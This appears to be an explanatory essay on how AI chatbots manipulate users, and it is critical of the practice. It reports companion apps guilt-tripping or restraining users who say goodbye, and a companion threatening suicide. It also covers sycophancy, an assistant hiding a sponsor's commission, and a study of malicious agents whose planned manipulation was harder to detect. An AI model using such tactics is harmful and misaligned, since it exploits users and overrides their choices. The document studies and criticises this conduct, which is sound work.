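| Restraining the user | "No, you're not going" | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carrying on with the conversation | 3% |

An audit like this shows what companies release, which an experiment with a custom-built chatbot cannot. But GPT-4o played the user, so the audit measured how often users might meet these tactics, not how they react. It also can't show who is responsible for the replies. On three of the apps, the researchers tested randomly chosen popular characters. Users create the characters on Character.ai, so some may be clingy because their creators wanted them to be. The researchers leave open whether the behaviour comes from developers' instructions or from training.

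Flourish shows that a chatbot can let users leave. It belongs to a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a social purpose, and it sold no premium extras at the time of the audit. Its conversations also have a natural end. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes brief chats with a character called Sunnie that lead into well-being exercises. The audit included only one such app, so it is unclear which of these differences mattered.

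### Staying to object

De Freitas and colleagues then tested the replies in three experiments with a total of 3,458 US adults (the abstract gives 3,300). In the first, 1,161 participants chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion based on GPT-4, and then said goodbye as the researchers had instructed. Jessie answered with either a kind farewell or one of five manipulative replies. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

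In the last experiment, 1,137 other people read one goodbye and a fictional app's reply, then rated from 0 to 100 how inclined they would be to stop using the app. The table combines both experiments.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Discomfort or pushback, among those who wrote back | Intent to stop using the app |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary farewell | 0.23 | 16 | Not coded | 45.6 |
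| Hint at something unsaid | 3.60 | 98 | 4.1% | 43.0 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 32.6% | 73.8 |
| Pressing for an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 10.9% | 60.2 |
| Leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 6.4% | 47.9 |
| Leaving hurts the chatbot | 0.93 | 42 | 20.8% | 70.0 |

Restraint drew the second-most messages of the five tactics, but it also provoked the most pushback and made people most eager to abandon the app. One participant answered it with "Are you threatening me?", and another, told that the chatbot existed only for them, wrote "you're going to stop existing lol". A company that looked only at message counts would treat both replies as engagement.

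In most of the compliance experiments, people who felt pushed could resist by doing less of what the machine asked. Here the machine's messages were meant to get a reply, so even people who wrote back to tell it to stop were complying. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had written back, and in about 75% of them the person said again that they were leaving.

Anger statistically accounted for part of the rise in messages and words with all five manipulative replies, but not for the extra time, which fits people sending quick, angry responses. When Jessie hinted at something unsaid, curiosity accounted for part of the rise in messages, words and time. Guilt and enjoyment accounted for none of these increases. Participants rated their feelings only after they had finished chatting, so some may have become angry during the argument that followed the manipulative reply rather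 than before it. The researchers call the anger reactance, but they did not measure whether people felt their freedom was threatened.

Politeness may have kept more people talking than anger did. About 43% of those who wrote back were courteous, while 15% objected. When Jessie grabbed one participant by the arm, the participant offered to talk again "after 8:00 pm EST". Nass and colleagues would have predicted much the same from their work on manners towards computers. It means that a user can feel obliged to stay without feeling angry.

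The often-quoted increase of "up to 14 times" applies only to the number of messages, and only to the hint. The average rose from 0.23 to 3.60 messages, an increase of over 14 times the original figure, which brought the total to nearly 16 times that figure. The messages averaged only about five words each. Jessie had said that it wanted to say something but not what it was, so anyone who wanted to know had to ask. Time in the chat rose about sixfold, from 16 seconds to 98.

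The ordinary farewell also left unusually little to reply to, since it contained only a wish for a peaceful day and no question or request. A friendly question, such as whether the user had plans for the evening, might also have kept people chatting for a while. The experiment didn't test this, so it can't separate the effect of manipulation from the effect of leaving a conversation unfinished.

The second experiment tested whether people need to know a chatbot for a while before such a hint works. Its 1,160 participants talked to Jessie for either 5 or 15 minutes, and the length made no detectable difference. The hint raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 out of 100 and left enjoyment unchanged. Ten extra minutes does little to build a relationship, though, and guilt may well work better on someone who has confided in a companion for a year.

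### Which tactics people hold against a company

In the last experiment, people rated every manipulative reply as more manipulative than a neutral one. They objected mainly to restraint and to claims that leaving would hurt the chatbot. Both tactics made people more inclined to warn others about the app and to think its maker deserved to be sued. The hint did neither, although it had been by far the most effective at keeping people in the chat.

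De Freitas and colleagues suggest that a pleasant tone hides the manipulation. But people in their study rated the hint as somewhat manipulative and apparently didn't mind, which suggests a slightly different explanation. Being asked about manipulation may have made them notice it, and people in a real chat might miss it. The neutral reply in this experiment was also rather curt ("Okay. That's all for now"), which may have made the hint look better by comparison.

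People can easily say they would leave an app when it is fictional. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot, 13 of whom shared parts of their chat histories. One woman told her companion to stop making sexual remarks. It apologised and then started again. Another time, when she tried to leave, it threatened to kill itself. She said she was now scared to try such a relationship again. The companion was a user-made version of a mentally ill character from a book, so this is again weak evidence about what the company intended.

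Another woman's companion would angrily block her during arguments, and she had to win it back. Her app allowed a fixed number of free messages a day, and she said arguing used them up "really fast, and then you have to pay for more". Her resistance could therefore show up as revenue as well as engagement. A third participant gave way when her companion acted jealous of her boyfriend, and began calling the boyfriend her "boy best friend".

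Six of the 16 relationships had ended by the time of the study. Chen and Hiniker recruited partly among people who had posted about their companions online, and participants chose which chats to share, so the study can't show how common any of this is. It does show that people notice the pressure, complain about it, and sometimes stay for months, which an audit with four exchanges misses.

### Whether resistance grows over weeks

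If pressure builds up, people who talk to a pushy or clingy chatbot every day should resist it more over time. Sensenig and Brehm's experiment gives some reason to expect this, because participants reacted most when they expected further orders. Several recent trials followed people for days or weeks, but none measured anger and counterarguing as main outcomes, so any resistance has to be inferred from other changes.

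In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to a version of the Llama model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to change how "relationship-seeking" it was, meaning how much humour, emotion, self-disclosure and interest in the user it showed. They used five levels, from cold and formal to intensely warm.

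At first, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as people came to like the warm versions less and the cold ones more. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed between the two and stayed steady, so the novelty of the warmth seems to have worn off. This looks more like the boredom that Cox and colleagues' polite chatbot caused than like reactance.

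From early on, people rated the most relationship-seeking AI lower than the moderate version and felt less attached to it. Kirk and colleagues write that highly relationship-seeking AI "triggers resistance", but they measured ratings and attachment, and people may simply have found it odd that a chatbot claimed to have lived experiences. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was somewhere between the neutral and moderate versions in warmth, which is close to the level people liked best.

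Attachment did not fade along with liking. Participants who had talked to warmer versions were sadder when conversations ended, and their sadness rose more steeply over the month than other participants' did. At the end, 44% of all participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye. The odds of doing so were twice as high as in a separate study whose participants had talked to the model only once. But much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when everyone was about to lose access, so it may reflect the approaching end more than a steadily growing bond.

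Google DeepMind's five-day trial comes closest to showing reactance that fades. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss their relationships with a chatbot every day. One version was personalised using a questionnaire the participant had filled in, another using summaries of the previous days' conversations, and a third was not personalised. After the first session, people with either personalised version reported taking less of its advice than people with the unpersonalised one. The researchers suggest that a chatbot may feel intrusive if it seems to know someone before they have built rapport, and that this feeling wears off.

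That explanation can't hold for both groups. On the first day, the version with a memory had no earlier conversations to draw on, so it had no more information about its users than the plain version did. Its instructions on how to personalise, which the plain version lacked, may have made its advice worse or its manner more presumptuous. The evidence that the gap faded is also mixed. The published estimates imply that by the fifth day it had halved for the questionnaire group but had shrunk by only about a quarter for the memory group, and the memory group's change could be due to chance.

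Users may never come to resist a chatbot that takes their side. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied 1,364 people in four groups. Three groups discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot in 12 sessions over three weeks, and the fourth had no chatbot. People with the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood from the start, and the feeling grew even though the chatbot kept no memory between sessions. They also reported stronger intentions to act on its advice than the other groups did.

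People dropped out at similar rates in every chatbot group, including the one with the challenging chatbot. This is mildly encouraging for designers who worry that disagreement drives users away. But participants earned a bonus for finishing, and people may be less willing to keep using such a chatbot when they aren't paid.

All these trials required people to keep using the chatbot, which removed the most natural way to resist its influence, quitting. In Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 981 people had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They averaged 5.32 minutes a day, barely above the minimum, and this hardly changed over the month. Those who used it for longer reported more emotional dependence on it, but it is unclear which caused which. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion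 Chatbot Use* (2025), a three-week trial of Replika, participants were also monitored to make sure they did the task every day.

Outside trials, many people stop using chatbots. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports a survey of Character.AI users in the United States, of whom 439 answered a follow-up. By then, 108, or about a quarter, no longer used chatbots at all. The real share could be higher or lower, because more than 60% of the original participants did not return. Some of those who stopped may have resented their companions, and others may have got bored or found a partner.

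### What users object to in real conversations

Companion apps are a special case, since most people talk to general assistants about work or everyday problems. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation will lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not their own, or act against their values. Other Claude models classified the conversations, so the researchers did not have to read them.

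Severe cases were rare. The most common type of severe case, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or made something up, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate and severe cases accounted for about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those on software. A laboratory study with a few hundred participants would probably include no severe cases.

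Users in the moderate and severe cases seldom pushed back and mostly asked for the influence, with questions like "what should I do" and "am I wrong". Claude sometimes answered in language as controlling as any in the reactance experiments, such as "do this now" or "you must leave", and users thanked it or asked for the next step. Brehm's theory can account for this, because a person who has asked to be told what to do has set aside the freedom that an order would threaten. The same words might infuriate her if the assistant interrupted her with them.

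Some users did object later. In about 50 conversations, people regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted, often to a partner or relative, and wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". They realized the message was a mistake when the recipient reacted badly. Most users who had come to believe a conspiracy theory and acted on it still expressed belief in it, and they had no comparable moment of discovery.

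Ratings followed the same pattern when Sharma and colleagues also examined over 500,000 interactions that users had marked with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. The share was well below average when users had acted against their own values or judgement. This last result is partly circular, because the classifier identified many of these conversations by users' expressions of regret, and people who regret a conversation are unlikely to praise it. Also, only some users leave ratings, and a rating covers the whole conversation rather than the advice in question.

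Still, an assistant trained on such ratings would learn to avoid only the influence that users discover and complain about. The researchers tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which are used to train assistants by predicting which answers people will like. On prompts designed to elicit answers that take over a user's judgement, choosing the answers that the model scored highest did not much change how often this happened.

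Researchers can detect users' awareness of influence in chat logs only when users express it. Someone who accepts Claude's verdict on her boyfriend and never mentions it again may have missed how one-sided it was, or noticed and agreed anyway. She may also have regretted accepting it later and told a friend instead of Claude. The researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they could not check whether she came back. Even a complaint doesn't prove that the influence failed, since *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research in which people recognized manipulative designs but still reported being influenced by them.

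Companies could fill much of this gap. A companion app could randomly assign users to receive either an ordinary farewell or one that hints at something unsaid, ask a small sample of each group what they thought the reply was for, and check how many of them still used the app three months later. That would distinguish users who missed the tactic from those who noticed it and stayed, and would also identify people who resisted by leaving without complaining.

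## What the evidence means for assistants that respect autonomy

Reactance can stop people from taking good advice, but it can also stop a salesperson from steering them. Researchers who design technology to change people's habits mostly worry that users will reject good advice, so they try to reduce reactance. Cox and colleagues cite Pinder and colleagues, who list designing for reactance as one of two key challenges in the field. Critics of manipulation argue that a company that lowers users' resistance while steering them has removed a protection.

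### An obstacle or a protection

Reducing reactance is easiest to justify when the advice is good and only its wording puts people off. *Two Sides of the Same Quip* reports an experiment in which 190 Americans who had not finished their COVID-19 vaccinations read a post attributed to a US health agency. Some read "You MUST get a COVID-19 vaccine as soon as you are eligible!" and others read a version that began "Please choose to". The forceful wording raised the perceived threat to freedom from 3.09 to 3.97 on a seven-point scale. People who felt more threatened reported more reactance, and those with more reactance viewed the vaccines less favorably. The researchers estimate that, through these two steps, the forceful wording lowered attitudes toward the vaccines by 0.24 points out of seven.

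That effect is small, and the evidence for the later steps is correlational. But both posts recommended the same vaccine, so anyone who turned against it because of the word "MUST" was reacting to the wording, not the vaccine. Reactance can even push people away from their own views, as it did when a stranger ordered the women in Sensenig and Brehm's experiment to defend opinions they already held. A gentle suggestion is also more accurate than a command, because the user can refuse.

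The critics' argument starts with influence that users can't see. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) defines covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of how an AI system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. People can't consent to influence they don't know about, and they may fail to resist it even if they wouldn't want it. If a company softens its assistant's wording but the assistant still steers users, they lose a warning sign without learning any more about how it is influencing them.

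An assistant can become manipulative without anyone at the company intending it. Carroll and colleagues note that training an AI system on people's approval gives it an incentive to win that approval by any means, including manipulation.

Both sides are partly right, but reactance is a poor warning sign. People feel it when a health agency writes "MUST" in capital letters, but not when a pleasant chatbot leaves out the best option. Designers shouldn't make assistants irritating just to keep users alert. But the critics' argument does support a condition that designers who remove the irritation should make sure users have a better way to tell when an assistant is working against them.

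### What makes influence manipulative

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) sorts most theories into three groups, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure that falls short of coercion.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum offer an influential version of the first theory. They define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition fits a hidden sponsor well, but not nagging or guilt trips, which people usually notice and still call manipulative. For example, a companion app that tells a departing user "I exist solely for you" does very little to hide its attempt to influence them.

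Carroll and colleagues also lean towards requiring covertness. They count influence that a person knows about as persuasion if the person meaningfully assents to it, and as coercion if not. The coercion claim seems too strong, since a customer who sees through a sales pitch and ignores it has not assented but has not been coerced either. The persuasion claim is more useful here because it depends on awareness and assent, which a reactance questionnaire doesn't measure.

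In *Manipulation*, Noggle (2025) tries to cover both trickery and pressure with one idea, that manipulation works by getting someone to make a mistake. He calls this the Mistake Account. In trickery, the mistake is a faulty mental state, such as a false belief, an emotion that doesn't suit the situation, or too much attention to something that hardly matters. In manipulative pressure, the mistake is acting against one's better judgement, as when a parent buys a phone to stop a teenager's nagging.

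According to the Mistake Account, reducing reactance is manipulative when it causes a mistake. Removing "MUST" from a message about a good vaccine is harmless because it only removes a distraction, but praising a customer so that she won't wonder who pays for the advice causes a mistake. On this view, manipulation is presumptively wrong, although extreme situations can justify it.

The philosopher Shlomo Cohen objects to this account. He questions whether pressure works by making people act against their better judgement, and whether the badness of a mistake can explain why manipulation so often feels like a violation. Charm is also a hard case. A customer who buys a bond because she likes the assistant may have no false beliefs, and it isn't obvious that liking a friendly chatbot is a mistake.

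Other philosophers would defend some of that charm. Sarah Buss argues that manipulation usually leaves people to make their own choices and is often benign, as in courtship. Cohen argues that calming someone's insecurities by non-rational means to make a conversation go more smoothly is manipulation, but not typically bad. These arguments are a reason not to treat every kind word from a chatbot as an attack on autonomy. They are weaker when the assistant is selling something, because the smoother conversation mostly benefits the seller.

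Some influence on other people is unavoidable, but that doesn't justify influencing them for a purpose they would object to. So a company can't justify choosing the tone that sells just because an assistant has to have some tone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar argument with the example of a man on a crowded subway train. He can't avoid bumping into people, but this doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

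Intent is harder to apply to software. An algorithm might try thousands of greetings, keep the ones that sell most, and end up with tactics that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Michael Klenk proposes that manipulators are negligent because they don't care whether their method shows the target any real reason to do what they want. By this standard, a company that tests its assistant only for sales is responsible for the tactics it finds, even if no one there decided to flatter users.

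### One customer and four assistants

Suppose Nadia has £20,000 in a current account that pays no interest, and she won't need the money for three years. The best three-year bond pays 4.5% a year. Another pays 4%, and its issuer pays her bank a commission on each sale. Her bank could offer her any of four assistants.

| Version | What it tells Nadia | Interest over three years if she agrees |
| --- | --- | --- |
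| Commanding | "You must move this into the 4.5% bond." | £2,700 |
| Polite | "Have you considered the 4.5% bond? It might suit you, as you won't need the money for a while." | £2,700 |
| Warm, hidden sponsor | "You've done brilliantly to save this much, Nadia! I think you'd love the 4% bond." | £2,400 |
| Polite, aim stated | "We earn a commission on the 4% bond, and my instructions are to recommend it. Other bonds may pay more." | £2,400 |

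(The figures ignore compound interest.)

The commanding assistant gives good advice in a way that may stop Nadia from taking it. One of the direct messages in Cox and colleagues' experiment was similar: "You should not buy a new larger television. You should save your money instead." If the order annoys Nadia so much that she leaves her money where it is, she loses £2,700, nine times what the hidden sponsor would cost her. That possible loss is the best argument for treating reactance as a problem. But Nadia may also take the bond despite her annoyance. The word "must" annoyed people who imagined having a smart thermostat, but it didn't make them significantly less likely to accept the new temperature.

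The polite assistant should do better, as the polite chatbot did in that experiment, though people there were choosing hypothetical dinners, not investing real money. But politeness isn't always more effective. Cox and colleagues cite research by Rea and colleagues on robots that encouraged people to exercise. People found the polite robot friendly but sometimes disingenuous, while the rude one made them feel more competitive and exercise harder.

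Low reactance to the warm assistant is misleading. Nadia would probably feel as free with it as with the polite one and might like it more, but it costs her £300. The closest evidence is the bookshop experiment, in which most users of the persuading chatbot reported no bias. That chatbot at least described the other books, whereas Nadia's assistant never mentions the better bond.

*Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions* (2025) suggests what an AI might do if instructed to lead people to worse choices. The agents used flattery, anxiety and reassurance. In one conversation, with a user who was unsure whether to report misconduct at work, the agent complimented the user's father and later brought up his love of Formula 1 and his dog, Barnaby. When agents planned their strategy beforehand, the manipulation was harder to detect and users went along with it more often. But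 the users were simulated too, so the study shows which tactics a model uses and provides little evidence about whether they would work on a human user like Nadia.

The assistant's compliments may matter less than what it leaves out. Praise and emojis did not reliably make the flood assistant more persuasive, and a plain assistant that mentioned only the 4% bond could well sell as many. Warmth does seem to make influence harder to notice, judging by how people rated friendliness in the survey by Muir and colleagues. They also rated it as harmless, but the survey covered only the harm a technique does in itself, such as the fear a threat causes. That excludes the £300 Nadia would lose by buying the sponsored bond, which would be the same whether the assistant charmed or bullied her into it.

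It is hard to say whether Nadia has been harmed. Carroll and colleagues discuss a definition under which an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. If Nadia would otherwise have left her money in the current account, the warm assistant has made her £2,400 richer. She is £300 worse off only compared with what she would have had with an honest assistant. Carroll and colleagues raise the same problem for recommender systems, where nobody agrees on what "no recommender" would mean. A bank could exploit this by pointing out, correctly, that its customers earn more interest than they did before.

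The Mistake Account handles this better. Nadia believes the assistant chose the bond because it suits her, and that belief is false whatever she would have done otherwise. Under this account, the commanding assistant manipulates her only if she gives in against her own judgement. If she decides 4.5% is a good rate and buys the bond despite the tone, she hasn't made a mistake.

The fourth assistant corrects Nadia's false belief about the recommendation. Stating a chatbot's aim and instructions roughly halved its influence in the British policy experiment, while the bookshop's "Sponsored" labels made no clear difference. Nadia's case is in between, because the assistant names both the commission and the instruction behind it. The assistant still doesn't tell her which bond pays more. A customer who is busy or trusts her bank might buy the 4% bond anyway, but she would be making an informed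 choice not to look further.

### Which design choices protect users

Politeness is useful in all four cases because it avoids needless resistance to good advice, but it isn't evidence that the advice is good. Humour is less reliable. The vaccine experiment also tested a joke that anyone who had survived an arcade ball pit as a child needn't worry about what was in the vaccine. People who found the post funnier reported less reactance, but the joke also raised reactance for other reasons, and this effect was nearly twice as large. The researchers suspect that some readers thought the joke flippant. A bank that jokes about a customer's life savings risks a similar reaction.

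Reminding people that they can refuse a request makes them more likely to agree, even though it seems like the most direct way to protect their freedom. In an early experiment, the French psychologists Nicolas Guéguen and Alexandre Pascual had someone ask strangers for bus money. About 10% gave some when simply asked, compared with 47.5% when the request ended with a reminder that they were free to accept or refuse. Christopher Carpenter's 2013 meta-analysis of 42 studies confirmed that this "but you are free" technique generally raises compliance, although it works less well when people don't have to decide at once. Cox and colleagues describe an experiment by Carpenter and Pascual in which a direct request followed by the reminder seemed less threatening than either a direct or a polite request, and got more people to agree.

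The strangers in the street surely knew that they could keep their change, so the reminder must have worked in some way other than by informing them. It may have removed a feeling of pressure that was stopping people from doing something they were happy to do, or it may have made the person asking seem considerate, so that refusing felt mean. The first would be a service to the listener and the second a sales technique, but researchers can't tell which happened from compliance rates alone.

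An experiment with savings products could test whether reminding customers that "the choice is yours" helps them follow their own judgement. Researchers would add the reminder to recommendations of bonds that suit the customer and bonds that don't. If it helps, more people should accept the suitable bonds, and the number who accept the unsuitable ones should stay the same or fall. If sales of both rise equally, the reminder is only making people more compliant. Until someone runs this test, a bank that adds the reminder to a sponsored recommendation deserves no credit for protecting choice.

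A reminder also has to be true in practice. Nadia isn't very free to refuse if the "Yes" button is large and green and the option to decline is three menus down. She can't choose the 4.5% bond if nobody mentions it. Showing her the alternatives and giving her a week to think would do more for her freedom than any sentence about it. The phrase's weaker effect on delayed decisions suggests that a pause might also make it less persuasive.

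A neutral tone makes sense for consequential advice because a plain answer contains less that is irrelevant to the decision. If a neutral assistant persuades Nadia, it is more likely to be because of something it told her about bonds. But a neutral tone doesn't reliably make an assistant less influential. The neutral flood assistant lowered people's confidence in the experts more than the warm one did. Cox and colleagues also cite a study by Metzger and colleagues in which people trusted chatbots more when they sounded authoritative, so a cool, expert manner can mislead too. People who are anxious about money may find a neutral assistant cold and stop asking it questions, so it would be sensible to let them choose a friendlier tone for everything except the recommendation.

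Stating aims and sponsors has stronger evidence behind it than any other option, but companies have good reason not to do it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* raises the concern that the backlash it found against the campaign could also deter governments and others with useful things to tell people. A bank that disclosed its aims would lose sales and goodwill to a rival that didn't. Voluntary disclosure is therefore likely to be rare, which is an argument for making it compulsory for everyone.

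A bank could also remove its reason to steer customers by earning the same commission on every bond, or none. It would then have much less to disclose. Carroll and colleagues expect much of the manipulation AI systems learn to come from incentives in their training, and think changing those incentives could prevent it. This seems more promising than asking an assistant to push one product and then warning customers about it. It wouldn't remove all bias, because the assistant might still have learned to say whatever gets high ratings.

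Letting people leave is the easiest of these options to justify. A manipulative savings assistant might say, "Before you go, there's one rate I haven't shown you." If the rate matters, the assistant should have shown it earlier. An exception is a true warning that protects the user, such as that their application isn't finished and the offer closes at midnight.

### Testing for detection and regret

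Most companies already ask whether customers are satisfied, but their answers wouldn't reveal the hidden sponsor. The bookshop's customers rated the persuading chatbot as highly as the neutral one. A bank should also test whether customers notice the persuasion. Carroll and colleagues point out that asking people whether an AI system influenced them may lead them to say yes, and that people can be wrong about how a system works. Asking them to name the favoured product avoids most of the first problem, because a guess will usually be wrong if there are enough products.

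Regret needs a separate test, because people may notice an influence and be glad of it. Suppose a bank gives 1,000 customers a plain assistant and another 1,000 a warm one, and both recommend the sponsored bond. The plain assistant sells 200 bonds and the warm one sells 300. The bank then tells all the buyers about the commission on the bond and the better rate elsewhere, and lets them cancel for free. If 20 of the plain assistant's buyers and 90 of the warm one's cancel, the warm assistant's lead shrinks from 100 sales to 30, which means most of its extra sales depended on customers not knowing about the commission and the better rate.

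Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people in advance how they would like a system to influence them, and asking afterwards whether they approve of any change. For Nadia, that could mean asking at the start whether she wants a single recommendation or a full list. Approval afterwards is harder to interpret, because the people whose writing assistants shifted their opinions mostly thought the assistants reasonable and might well have approved of the shift too. The bank should therefore explain the commission before asking Nadia whether she approves. Carroll and colleagues also note that platforms have a conflict of interest here. An outside auditor would be more likely than the bank to publish an awkward result.

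### Company rules

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised the Model Spec, its rules for how its models should behave, to rest on five values. One is to facilitate human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI wants its models to consider how users might respond to relevant information or a chance to think again, since someone might later regret an angry email. A model can raise such points, but it should not treat its guess about what a user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. In Nadia's case, this supports the polite assistant, which can tell her what she loses by leaving £20,000 in a current account but must then let her leave it there.

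It is less clear that the Spec would remedy the problem of the hidden sponsor. OpenAI also wants its models to be truthful about what they know and do, which should rule out lying about a commission. But a bank could give its assistant a catalogue that contains only the 4% bond and never mention the commission. The assistant would then recommend the bond without lying, because it wouldn't know about the commission. Rules about a model's behaviour can't prevent this, so the duty to disclose the commission has to fall on the bank.

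OpenAI also retired most of its detailed guidance on style, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that style should now depend more on users' preferences. That respects people's tastes, but people tend to prefer chatbots that agree with them, so assistants should not treat a preference for a warm style as a preference for flattering answers. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A bank with a lawful interest in one of several decent products is one such case. According to KIberblick, OpenAI acknowledges that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

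Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should think and behave, deals with manipulation more directly. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic tells Claude not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their rational agency, and to appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. Anthropic also gives Claude a test: if it would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. The warm assistant would fail this test if it knew about the commission. Businesses that use Claude may restrict what it does but may not turn it against the users it is talking to.

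The disclosure test is good because it doesn't depend on whether the user feels pushed. Its weakness is that the model applies it to itself. A model that learned in training to open with a compliment may not flag the habit as uncomfortable to disclose.

### Laws

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban can apply even if the company did not intend to change anyone's behaviour. However, the technique must lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

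That last condition probably excludes Nadia's case, because it would be hard to call £300 over three years significant harm, particularly if she is better off than before. A chatbot that talked pensioners into losing their savings would be a much stronger case, and a separate part of Article 5 bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or their social or economic situation. Consumer protection and financial advice rules are likely to matter more for ordinary hidden commissions.

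California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, has applied since January 2026. As enacted, it requires operators to tell users that a companion is an AI if a reasonable person might otherwise think it human, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. The law has no rule against guilt-tripping a user who says goodbye. It also excludes chatbots that a business uses only for customer service, so it would not cover Nadia's assistant, even if the assistant had a warm tone.

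In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services for comment. The draft would require providers of emotional companionship to offer an easy way to exit and to stop promptly when a user asks to leave, by button or keyword. It would also forbid them to use algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or emotional traps to lead users into unreasonable decisions. Answering a goodbye with a hint at something unsaid, which kept people talking longest in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, would be hard to reconcile with the duty to stop promptly.

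The draft's approach to exits is easier to enforce than a general ban on manipulation, because an inspector can type "goodbye" into an app 200 times and count the replies, much as De Freitas and colleagues did, without deciding what manipulation is or proving that anyone was harmed. Hidden sponsors would be nearly as easy to detect if companies had to file their assistants' instructions and commissions with a regulator. Neither Article 5 nor the California law requires a company to find out whether its users noticed that an assistant was steering them, or whether they would have chosen differently if they had known.
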